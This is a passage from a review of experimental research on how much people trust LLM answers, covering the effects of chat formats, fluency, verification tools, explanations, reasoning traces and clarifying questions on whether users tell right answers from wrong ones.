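Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a similar pattern among 405 people in Poland, most of them women. Each person read four short health texts as screenshots of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a discussion forum post. Two texts were true according to a fact-checking service: vitamin C doesn't prevent infections, and bathing the feet in warm water helps to reduce a fever, though the evidence for this is limited. Two were false: one promoted drinking one's own urine as a treatment, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. The table gives the average credibility ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

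| Format | True texts | False texts | Gap | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 | 2.67 |
| LLM conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 | 2.82 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 | 3.02 |

On average, people found the LLM conversation about as credible as the article (p = 0.199), but they rated false texts 0.38 points higher in the conversation. Their ratings of true texts hardly changed, whereas a general readiness to believe chatbots would have raised both. People still tended to doubt the false texts, whose average rating stayed below the midpoint of 3 in every format.

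The forum had the highest average, but its lead over the LLM conversation was significant only for false texts (p = 0.032), not overall (p = 0.077). So errors can become more believable even when people don't think they are reading an AI's words. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that conversational formats in general encourage less careful judgement. Their forum doesn't test that idea cleanly, because the writer's username hinted at expertise in health and the page had voting buttons. The article also had a photograph and sharing buttons, which the LLM conversation lacked.

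It's also possible that articles and encyclopedia pages make people more critical, rather than chats making them less so. Testing this would require a plain version of the text, with no recognisable format. According to Anderl and colleagues, Huschens and colleagues (2023) included one in *Do you trust ChatGPT?* and found that people considered Wikipedia, ChatGPT and raw text equally credible when the ChatGPT version did little to draw attention to its conversational nature. Anderl and colleagues infer that people have to notice the conversation for it to have an effect. But the Polish participants saw only a still image of a conversation, and it affected their judgement of false texts.

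The Polish result makes it unlikely that the effect came from ChatGPT's novelty in 2023. Among people who read the LLM conversations, how often they used LLMs had almost no correlation with how credible they found the texts (0.01), although a group of 146 is too small to rule out a weak connection. The experiment used only two false texts, so it can't show how far the effect extends to other health claims.

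### Trusting the encyclopedia but believing the chatbot

At the end of both British experiments, participants rated how trustworthy they found information from encyclopedias, chatbots and voice assistants in general. They rated encyclopedias highest, with no significant difference between the other two. But when rating the answers themselves, they had found the encyclopedia's version the least credible.

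Participants in focus groups at Penn State also used ChatGPT to search for information but said they didn't trust the results, because it did not give references as Wikipedia and Google did. Anderl and colleagues' results suggest that people can have a low opinion of chatbots as a source and still be more inclined to believe a particular answer from one. Users who say they distrust chatbots may therefore not be well protected against their errors.

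One possible reason is that people rate a source in general by its reputation, but rate a single answer by the impression it makes. People may also hold an encyclopedia to a higher standard, so that a contradiction looks worse there than in a chat. That would explain why errors reduced the encyclopedia's credibility more, but not why its answers were less credible on average. Anderl and colleagues did not test either explanation.

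### Does it feel like a conversation, or is it just easy to read?

Anderl and colleagues asked participants about several experiences that might explain the difference between formats, including social presence. Participants rated social presence at 3.7 out of 7 for the text chatbot in the first experiment and 3.5 in the second, compared with 3.4 and 3.3 for the voice assistant and 2.5 and 2.6 for the encyclopedia. People who felt more presence also tended to find the information more credible. Anderl and colleagues suggest that people apply the norms of human conversation to a chat, including the expectation that a speaker is trying to tell the truth.

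As in other studies of social presence, the link between presence and credibility may not be causal. The researchers also measured presence only once, after all the answers, so presence may help to explain why people who felt it gave higher ratings overall, but it can't explain why they were more lenient towards the inaccurate answers in particular.

A second possible explanation is processing fluency, which is how easy a message feels to take in. Simple words, large print, high contrast and previous exposure to the claim all increase it. In many experiments, people rated the same statement as more credible when it was easier to process, apparently because they took the ease as a sign of truth. The study of health texts in Poland found a weak version of this effect. The more familiar a claim was, the more credible people found it, whether it was true or false.

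Errors can also be harder to notice in text that is easy to read. In *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (2008), Song and Schwarz asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although the ark was Noah's. Fewer people made the mistake when the typeface was hard to read. On this account, readers miss errors in a smooth answer because nothing in it makes them slow down.

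However, processing fluency cannot explain why people believed chatbots and voice assistants more than the encyclopedia. People found the voice assistant the hardest to follow (5.6 and 5.5 out of 7 for ease, compared with 6.0 and 5.9 for the encyclopedia), yet they believed it more than the encyclopedia. The text chatbot and the encyclopedia were about equally easy to follow, as expected, since their words were identical. People also reported making about the same mental effort with all three formats. This counts against the idea that people concentrate less in a chat, though they may not be good at judging their own effort.

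Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that the fluent language of LLMs masks errors. Their experiment doesn't support this, because they kept the texts as similar as possible across formats. An experiment testing this would have to vary how fluent the writing is.

Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared chatbots that differed in how fluently they wrote and in whether they hallucinated, or made things up. The university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports the main finding, that people rated an eloquent chatbot that got things wrong as highly as a curt one that got them right.

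The experiment included both true and false content, but this comparison alone doesn't show whether fluency affected how well participants could tell true from false. Two invented sets of credibility ratings illustrate why.

| | Curt and wrong | Curt and right | Fluent and wrong | Fluent and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency helps every answer | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Fluency hides errors | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

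In both rows, the fluent, wrong chatbot gets the same rating as the curt, right one. In the first row, fluency raises every answer's rating by a point, and people still rate right answers a point above wrong ones, which would be a change in acceptance bias. In the second row, people rate right and wrong answers the same when the writing is fluent, which would be a loss of discrimination.

Either way, the Radboud result means that good writing can make up for wrong answers in people's ratings. It is less clear that processing fluency was the reason. Eloquent writing also suggests an educated author, and a curt answer may seem unhelpful or rude. Eloquent answers are usually longer too, and length alone can raise people's confidence.

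### A chattier style and a button for checking

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar varied how conversational an AI's replies were in an experiment with 477 people who believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list and sent it to the assistant, which always replied with misinformation, such as the claim that ginger could be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the claims more credible when the assistant was more conversational, according to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

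Liao and Sundar attribute this to the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. A conversational assistant brought this belief to mind less, and people trusted the assistant more. If this explanation is right, people relied on a poor guide to accuracy, because an assistant's ability to detect emotions has no bearing on whether ginger treats cancer.

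Since all the answers were false, the experiment can't show whether the conversational style changed how well people could tell true answers from false ones. The style might have made true answers more credible by just as much. Still, the result shows that a conversational style can make even absurd claims more believable, which is harmful regardless of its effect on true ones.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways for the assistant to encourage checking. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them had to click it before continuing, while the rest could ignore it. A final group had neither icon nor button. The icon alone did not reduce trust. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and that nearly half of participants checked the answer when doing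 so was optional.

The result for the icon is easy to interpret because people were randomly assigned to see it or not. The result for clicking is harder to interpret because, when clicking was optional, those who clicked may have been more sceptical to begin with.

Suppose half the participants are sceptics who would rate a false claim 2 out of 7, and the rest are believers who would rate it 6. Without a button, the average rating is 4. If a button has no effect on ratings but only the sceptics click it, the people who clicked average 2. That looks like a large drop in trust compared with the group that had no button, although nobody has changed their mind. The average for everyone who was offered the button is still 4.

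In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave people a chatbot along with fact-checking tools. They found that whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on the person, with some always checking and others never doing so. The people who most need an optional button for checking answers may therefore be the least likely to use it.

The fairest test of the button is to compare everyone who was offered it, including those who ignored it, with everyone who wasn't. The required button makes this simpler because people have no choice about clicking. If average trust were lower among everyone given a button than among those without one, that would be good evidence that checking itself reduces trust. Liao and Sundar's main conclusion is about people who chose to check, so it doesn't by itself show whether checking reduced their trust or they were more sceptical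 to begin with.

A button could still help by getting more people to check. In the British experiments, only about 7% of participants admitted to looking up any of the facts online, regardless of the format they saw. A far larger share used Liao and Sundar's buttons. The two figures come from different tasks, but clicking a button is much less work than starting a separate search.

A good checking tool should lower the credibility of false answers while maintaining or raising that of true ones. When every answer in the experiment is false, a button that makes people doubt everything would look as successful as one that helps them find errors. The experiment would also need true answers to distinguish between the two.

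### Watching someone else's conversation

Participants in the British and Polish experiments watched recordings or read screenshots of someone else's conversations with an AI instead of talking to one themselves, and they may not have cared about the answers. Anderl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that it probably led them to underestimate the effect of conversation, because taking part should feel more social than watching.

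That is plausible, but people who take part can also discover errors in ways a spectator can't, by asking a follow-up question, requesting a source or pointing out that the answer contradicts itself. Biswas and Lin found that users visibly did something like this in more than a quarter of their replies to checkable claims. People also ask about things that matter to them, which could make them more careful or, if they are hoping for a particular answer, less careful. So it's hard to predict whether the effect would be larger or smaller in real use.

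Liao and Sundar's participants exchanged messages with an assistant, and its conversational style made false claims more credible. This is evidence that the effect also occurs when people take part in the conversation, although each participant sent only one question, chosen from a list. The experiment included no true answers, so it couldn't test whether a chat format makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones. The evidence for that comes from the British and Polish experiments, which included true answers but no interaction.

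Anderl and colleagues describe their findings as similar to those of *Comparing traditional and LLM-based search for consumer choice* (2023), by Spatharioti and colleagues, an experiment in which people did their own searching. But people who used the LLM got different information from people who used a traditional search engine, so the difference in their judgements may have come partly from what they read.

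## Do explanations help users tell right answers from wrong ones?

Explanations seem to let users check an AI's answers, accepting those whose reasons make sense and rejecting the rest. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, have long hoped that people would use explanations this way. LLM chatbots now explain most of their answers by default. If people do use explanations this way, the explanations should help them tell right answers from wrong ones, not just make them more willing to accept answers.

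### Reasons with nothing in them

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) is based on a psychology experiment published in 1978, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% agreed. With the reason "because I'm in a rush", 94% agreed. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", although that is true of everyone using a photocopier.

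Eiband and colleagues tested whether empty reasons also work when a computer gives them. Thirty people used a mock-up of a diet app to choose a day's meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, for example that the app had worked out calories and nutrients from the mother's details. The other ten saw empty ones, for example that the recommendation would bring the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm".

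The typical answer to the questions about trust was 4 out of 5 with empty explanations, about the same with real ones, and mostly 3 with none. People who saw empty explanations also tended to say they understood how the algorithm processed the data. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four out of ten did in each of the other two groups. The groups are so small that this difference could be chance, and all the participants had a background in IT. Choosing the salad also wasn't clearly a mistake, so the study suggests that empty explanations might raise trust but doesn't show whether they lead people into errors.

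Explanations don't always raise trust. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) notes that in the photocopier experiment, the empty reason no longer had an effect when the stakes were higher, while the real reason still did. It also describes Kizilcec's 2016 study of an algorithm that graded students, in which explaining the grading procedure tended to increase trust, but adding the details of the calculation reduced it.

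*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared systems that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. Explanations lowered people's stated trust in the most accurate system and did not raise it for the other two. People did not trust the least accurate system with or without explanations. As with the ratings of ELIZA, people seem hard to persuade when they can see for themselves that a system is bad.

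### More agreement, whether or not the AI is right

Several experiments had seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it would improve their scores. For example, people picking out fake hotel reviews improved to 75% accuracy with the AI's help, but they would have reached 87% by always agreeing with it.

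Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some people saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighting of the words that mattered most in a review or a written argument for a logic question.

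People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations brought no significant improvement over showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A greater tendency to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong, would produce this pattern when the AI and the user are equally good at the task.

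In a pilot study with the beer reviews, some people saw highlighted evidence for both the positive and the negative verdict. This made them less likely to accept wrong advice, perhaps because they considered the alternative, but they did worse overall than people who saw evidence for only one verdict. In the main study, Bansal and colleagues also tried showing both sides only when the AI was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy.

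### When an explanation makes checking easy

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that the explanations in earlier experiments had saved people little work in checking the AI's answers. If an AI answers a question about a passage, following its explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage. If it estimates the calories in a meal by adding up the ingredients, the user has to estimate each ingredient to check the total. Accepting the answer is by far the easiest option in both cases. Vasconcelos and colleagues see over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh effort against reward, and they predicted that explanations would reduce it when they make checking much easier than doing the task alone.

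In five studies, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the task was easy, people accepted wrong answers about as often with explanations as without them, which matches earlier research. When the task was harder, explanations reduced over-reliance, and they reduced it more if they were easy to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. The last study measured how much money explanations were worth to people, and this was higher when the task was harder or the explanation was simpler.

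These results are good evidence against the idea that people ignore explanations out of a fixed mental habit. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because following a proposed route is much easier than finding one. Answers to many of the questions people ask chatbots can't be checked this way. If a chatbot says that Brazil has 213 million inhabitants, the user can't verify the number from the explanation. They can only judge whether the explanation is coherent and supports the answer, or look for a source.

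### Explanations, sources and contradictions in LLM answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. People's final answers agreed with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in nine of the 13 where it was wrong. The participants said they judged answers by the explanations, by whether ChatGPT contradicted itself, and by its sources. The researchers studied all three of these cues.

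The main experiment had 308 participants in the US. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with one reply from an invented LLM called Theta. The reply could be right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources, and every participant saw each of the eight combinations once. Participants could open the links but had to agree not to search the web, and nobody told them which answers were right.

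Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer correctly. They asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was right and why the wrong answer was right, and it did both. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta. The last four columns are calculated from these rates, and the last one assumes people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI.

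| Theta's reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c | Good decisions per 100 if the AI is right 50% of the time | Good decisions per 100 if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 | 44.5 | 62.7 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 | 47.7 | 72.1 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 | 52.6 | 69.2 |
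| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 | 51.5 | 74.2 |

A negative d' is unusual and means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues had picked questions whose wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the two increases, so this is weak evidence that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

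Explanations also made people more confident in their own answers, whether Theta was right or wrong. People rated explanations about as highly as justifications when the answer was wrong as when it was right (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). When Theta gave only an answer, people wanted to ask a follow-up question about 70% of the time, compared with 28% when it added an explanation. Explanations can therefore discourage questions that might expose an error. Replies with explanations were also much longer, and length alone can raise confidence, so the content of the explanations may not have caused all of these effects.

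Sources, by contrast, made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and this difference in effect was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Even so, people with sources could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, and they accepted 68% of the wrong ones. The best format also depends on the AI's accuracy. When the AI is right 50% of the time, sources alone lead to the most good decisions. When it is right 90% of the time, sources with an explanation do, because they lead people to accept more answers and most of those answers are right.

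People opened a link in only about a quarter of the replies that included links, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% of those who saw sources but didn't open them and 20% of those who were shown none. People chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful. Still, nearly two thirds of those who opened a source accepted the wrong answer, although the sources were mostly accurate.

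The links in this experiment were real and relevant. LLM search tools often make statements that their sources don't support, and earlier chatbots sometimes invented sources. Several of Kim's participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Bad links might therefore make users accept more answers without helping them find errors, though this experiment did not test such links.

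More detailed evidence can lower people's trust in an AI without changing how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that splits an LLM's answer into separate claims and shows which ones the source papers support. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited LLM-written drafts with this tool, and did a similar task with ordinary source citations. They trusted the LLM less when using the detailed tool (3.68 out of 7, against 4.22), but kept just as much of its text. They also found the tool harder to use. The study measured reliance by how many words people changed, so it can't show whether they corrected the LLM's errors.

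Contradictions were the other cue in Kim's experiment. Three of ChatGPT's 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one (p = 0.002).

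That difference suggests that some people read explanations critically. But the contradictions appeared in only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons, and none appeared with a right answer. The 70% figure is also striking because anyone who compared the two numbers in the Brazil example would have found the mistake, with no outside knowledge and much less effort than a search. Even an explanation that is easy to check helps only the users who check it.

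### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Many recent LLMs write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, known as a reasoning trace. Palod and colleagues, whose participants judged answers to hard exam problems, tested whether seeing this trace helps. They randomly divided people into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

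- the full trace from DeepSeek R1, the LLM that had solved the problems
- a summary of the trace by another LLM
- an argument that the answer was right, which a third LLM wrote afterwards
- arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards

The table gives the results, with d' and the share of correct judgements calculated from the acceptance rates.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | d' |
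|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Traces raised the acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left the acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. People who saw traces made as many correct judgements as people who saw arguments on both sides, though they rejected fewer right answers and accepted more wrong ones. The paper's table therefore doesn't support its abstract, which describes traces and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative" and says that only arguments on both sides improved people's ability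 to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues also measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest with the answer alone (47.3%) and lower with every kind of explanation, from 43.9% with one-sided arguments to 40.9% with two-sided ones. Yet they write in their abstract that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust. One-sided arguments come closest to fitting that claim, because they made people accept slightly more wrong answers, but they also made people accept many more right ones.

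Each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, which is too few to settle much of this. Palod and colleagues compared every other group with the one that saw two-sided arguments, and found two significant differences in how people judged the answers. Compared with that group, people who saw only the answer made fewer correct judgements (p = 0.032), and people who saw one-sided arguments accepted more wrong answers (p = 0.017). People who saw traces didn't differ significantly from that group in any of these judgements, and the researchers didn't test traces against the answer alone.

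Even the significant results are uncertain. There were 12 such comparisons, so a false positive would not be surprising. A simpler analysis in the same paper puts the advantage of two-sided arguments over the answer alone at 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0. A rough test of traces against the answer alone gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the acceptance of right answers, but it treats all the judgements as independent. Each person made several, so the real evidence is weaker. At most, the experiment suggests that two-sided arguments probably protect people from wrong answers better than one-sided ones do, and that traces may help about as much overall.

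People's opinions of the traces suggest why they might help. After each problem, participants said whether the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful, compared with 36% when they didn't. Based on the published figures, the AI was wrong in about 45% of the helpful cases and 56% of the unhelpful ones. Rejecting answers with unhelpful traces therefore helped, but people relied on helpfulness more than this small difference in accuracy justified.

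The benefit also seems to depend on what people already know. Among those who said they couldn't solve a problem, 47% of judgements were correct with the answer alone and 59% with a trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, the figures were 80% and 64%. These subgroups are smaller still, but the pattern makes sense. People who can solve the problem have a better way to check the answer than reading the AI's reasoning, and a long, confident trace may lead them not to use it.

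### A persuasive explanation is not always a faithful one

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the AI produced its answer. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) calls this property fidelity and contrasts it with text that is merely in the style of an explanation. Kim's explanations were of the second kind, because ChatGPT wrote them to defend answers the researchers had chosen. Palod's one-sided arguments were too, because one LLM solved the problem and another wrote the arguments.

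Readers can't easily tell whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. In Palod's experiment, people said 83% of the time that the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, more than for any other explanation. They said this only 57% of the time for the reasoning traces, which were the only text the model had produced on the way to its answer. In Kim's first study, nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's explanations gave at least some idea of how it had found its answers, especially when it listed steps or sources. Others, who knew more about LLMs, disagreed. One said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

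Reasoning traces do not necessarily show how a model reached its answer either. Researchers have found that traces sometimes leave out what led to the answer, and that models can reach right answers through traces that make no sense to a reader. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also seem to show users summaries instead of the full traces, which puts users a step further from the model's computation.

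An explanation's faithfulness to how the AI reached its answer may matter less than it seems when the user wants to know whether the answer is right. A valid proof shows that a theorem is true even if the AI guessed the theorem and wrote the proof afterwards. The user needs an explanation that would look worse if the answer were wrong, and enough skill to notice the difference. Faithfulness matters more when the user wants to predict how the AI will behave next time. Suppose a doctor believes that an AI diagnosed a patient from a scan, but it relied on the hospital's name. Even if that diagnosis was correct, the doctor will trust the AI in cases where it is unreliable.

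People do sometimes respond to whether an explanation truthfully reflects how a system reached its answer. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* compared truthful explanations with random ones. With the system that was right 76% of the time, people followed its advice most often when the explanations were truthful and went against it most often when they were random. People have a reason to look at the explanations when a system makes some mistakes, and random ones are easy to recognise as nonsense. An LLM's unfaithful explanations are much harder to spot because they are fluent and relevant.

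A faithful explanation can also make a good system seem less accurate than it is. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people used an AI that classified images and explained its decisions. When the explanations made little sense to a human, people significantly underestimated the AI's accuracy, even though they had seen it work. An AI that reaches right answers in a way people find strange may therefore seem more reliable if it gives a familiar justification than if it gives a true one.

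### Do reasons make an AI seem more intelligent?

Nourani's participants judged accuracy. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found evidence that explanations also make an AI seem more capable. It tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. Adding explanations raised people's ratings of the AI on a scale that combines reliability and competence. Overall trust rose whether the explanations were rules, pictures or ordinary language, though rules raised five of the six separate trust scores and language only one.

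Lu, Feng and colleagues at Tufts University measured perceived intelligence directly, using the Godspeed scale, in *Towards Human-Robot Co-Creative Collaboration Through Interactive Task Dialogue*. Eighteen students worked with three versions of a robot arm to decorate a dummy cake for Jo, a two-year-old who wanted to try macarons and disliked cherries. One version only followed instructions. Another made random suggestions and gave empty reasons, for example that a decision was smart because it made a positive difference. The third used an LLM to make suggestions that suited Jo and gave relevant reasons, for example that a macaron would add a sweet taste.

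The students rated the third robot as significantly more intelligent than the other two (p = 0.002). They rated the robot with empty reasons no higher than the one that made no suggestions (p = 0.93), so talking and giving reasons were not enough to make a robot seem intelligent. Seventeen of the 18 students said they would choose the third robot for another cake, and the students also rejected fewer of its suggestions.

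Lu and colleagues emphasise the reasons, but the robot that gave better reasons also made better suggestions. The robot with empty reasons sometimes proposed putting a cherry on Jo's cake, and a student who knew what Jo liked would think less of it whatever reason it gave. To separate the effect of the reasons from that of the suggestions, an experiment would need one robot that makes good suggestions with empty reasons and another that makes bad suggestions with persuasive ones. The second would be closer to an LLM that defends a wrong answer. But the students could tell whether a suggestion suited Jo, while chatbot users usually can't tell whether an answer is right.

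## What happens when the AI asks questions or asks for feedback?

Explanations give users more to read, whereas questions require them to contribute something. A conversational AI can ask its users for three different things:

- Before it answers, it can ask a clarifying question about what the user needs, such as how much they want to spend.
- After it answers, it can ask for feedback, meaning a verdict on the answer or a correction. Creative PenPal did this when it asked whether users liked each sketch.
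- It can ask a reasoning question, which makes the user think about whether a claim is justified.

Researchers have mostly studied these separately, and the effects differ so much that it isn't useful to ask whether questions in general raise trust.

### Clarifying questions before an answer

People's requests often leave out things an assistant needs to know, so many LLM assistants now ask clarifying questions before they answer. This should lead to better answers. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether these questions also change how carefully people check the answers.

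The 180 participants each used a chat assistant for three everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds, planning a night in New York or renting a flat in Chicago. Each task had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a choice that was up to the user. In one task, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week, but could install it themselves or have someone else do it. A list of the requirements stayed on the screen throughout.

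The assistant asked half of the participants about their preferences on two of the three parts and followed their answers. It asked the other half nothing and followed preferences picked at random. Everyone received one response that met all the requirements and two that each broke one requirement. In the lock task, a faulty response might match the user's preference for installing the lock themselves but recommend one that took two weeks to arrive. Zheng and colleagues assembled every response from paragraphs that LLMs had written in advance, so the responses had the same structure and about the same length whether or not the assistant asked questions.

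Participants then accepted the response unchanged or marked the parts they wanted changed. Those who had answered clarifying questions accepted 76% of the correct responses, compared with 61% among those who were asked nothing (p = 0.039). They also accepted more of the faulty responses, 52% compared with 39% (p = 0.034). Everyone had to spend at least 20 seconds reviewing each response, but those who had answered questions spent an average of 55.0 seconds and the others 80.7. They were quicker even when the response was correct, so the difference wasn't only due to time spent dealing with errors.

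These acceptance rates give a d' of 0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them, so people were about equally good at telling correct responses from faulty ones. But c fell from 0 to −0.38, so people became more willing to accept responses, whether correct or faulty. The calculation is only an illustration, because it pools people who each judged just three responses, and because people sometimes requested changes when they wanted a different option but hadn't suspected an error. They did so for 19% of responses when the assistant had asked no questions, and for 11% when it had.

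People therefore accepted more responses partly because the responses suited them better, which is a real benefit. This could also explain some of the extra faulty responses they accepted. Someone who misses a fault will still ask for a change if they dislike the hotel, but not if they like it. But this can't explain all of them, because people were also worse at finding faults in the parts the questions had covered. The table shows the results for faulty responses.

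| | No questions | Questions asked, fault in a part they covered | Questions asked, fault in the other part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole response | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Accepted the faulty part | 57% | 72% | 59% |
| Named the fault in a request for changes | 38% | 23% | 37% |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the fault | 50% | 37% | 43% |

The last two columns differ significantly in every row except the bottom one. People who were asked questions did nearly as well as those who were asked nothing when the fault was in the part the questions had not covered, though Zheng and colleagues did not test that comparison directly. Clarifying questions seem to have made people less careful mainly about what they had just discussed.

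At the end, the researchers explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Those who had noticed the fault had accepted the faulty part only 24% of the time. Those who had only suspected that something was wrong had accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves when using AI.

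This is one experiment, and its p-values for acceptance are mostly between 0.02 and 0.04, so it needs repeating. Participants didn't have to use the plan they accepted. They could also find the faults by comparing the response with the list of requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a fault of this kind, but only one found a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources. Users may already miss factual errors so often that clarifying questions can't make them miss many more.

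### Feeling understood

Zheng and colleagues explain their results with conversational grounding, a theory that Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan set out in 1991. When people talk, they keep checking that they understand each other well enough to go on. One person asks "The blue one?", the other says "Yes, the blue one", and both treat the matter as settled. An AI's clarifying question and the user's answer can serve the same purpose. If the AI's response then follows the user's choice, the user has good evidence that the AI understood them.

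Users can see whether a response follows what they told the assistant, but this is not evidence that the assistant got everything else right. For example, someone who said they would install a lock themselves can see that the response respects this. They may then assume that everything about the installation has been dealt with, including the delivery date, which they never discussed.

The questionnaire results fit this account. People who had answered the assistant's questions gave it 5.4 out of 7 for understanding what mattered to them, compared with 4.9 from the others. They were also more satisfied (5.3 versus 4.9), felt they had fewer requirements to keep track of (4.9 versus 5.3), and felt less need to double-check the plans (5.1 versus 5.7).

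Alternatively, the asking may have had no effect, and people may have relaxed because the response suited them. The parts that the questions covered followed the user's own choice, while the remaining part followed a random one, and people may check a recommendation more closely when they don't like it. Zheng and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations, and they suspect both are true. They argue that a good fit alone might not explain why people felt less need to double-check the response as a whole. That argument isn't very strong, since a plan that suits someone in most respects may just look finished. A better test would include an assistant that already had people's preferences, for example from a form they had filled in a week earlier, and gave the same tailored responses without asking anything.

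The two groups' scores did not differ significantly on three items from a standard trust questionnaire. Yet 81% of the people who had answered clarifying questions agreed, at least mildly, that being asked made them trust the final response more. They may have been wrong about what influenced them, or they may have trusted that response more without changing their opinion of the assistant, which Lee and See would call highly specific trust. Either way, a company that monitored only trust and satisfaction would see stable trust and happier users but miss that those users were letting more errors through.

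### Asking users to correct the AI

Clarifying questions give users some work to do before they see an answer, while requests for corrections have them work on the AI's mistakes. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports a study of requests for corrections in which 153 people reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds. Participants believed an AI had drawn a box around each human face, but the researchers had drawn the boxes and had deliberately got 18 photographs wrong by missing a face or boxing something else.

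All participants said whether the boxes in each photograph were right. About half also had to fix the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds. To make this believable, the researchers made them wait 45 seconds while the system "updated".

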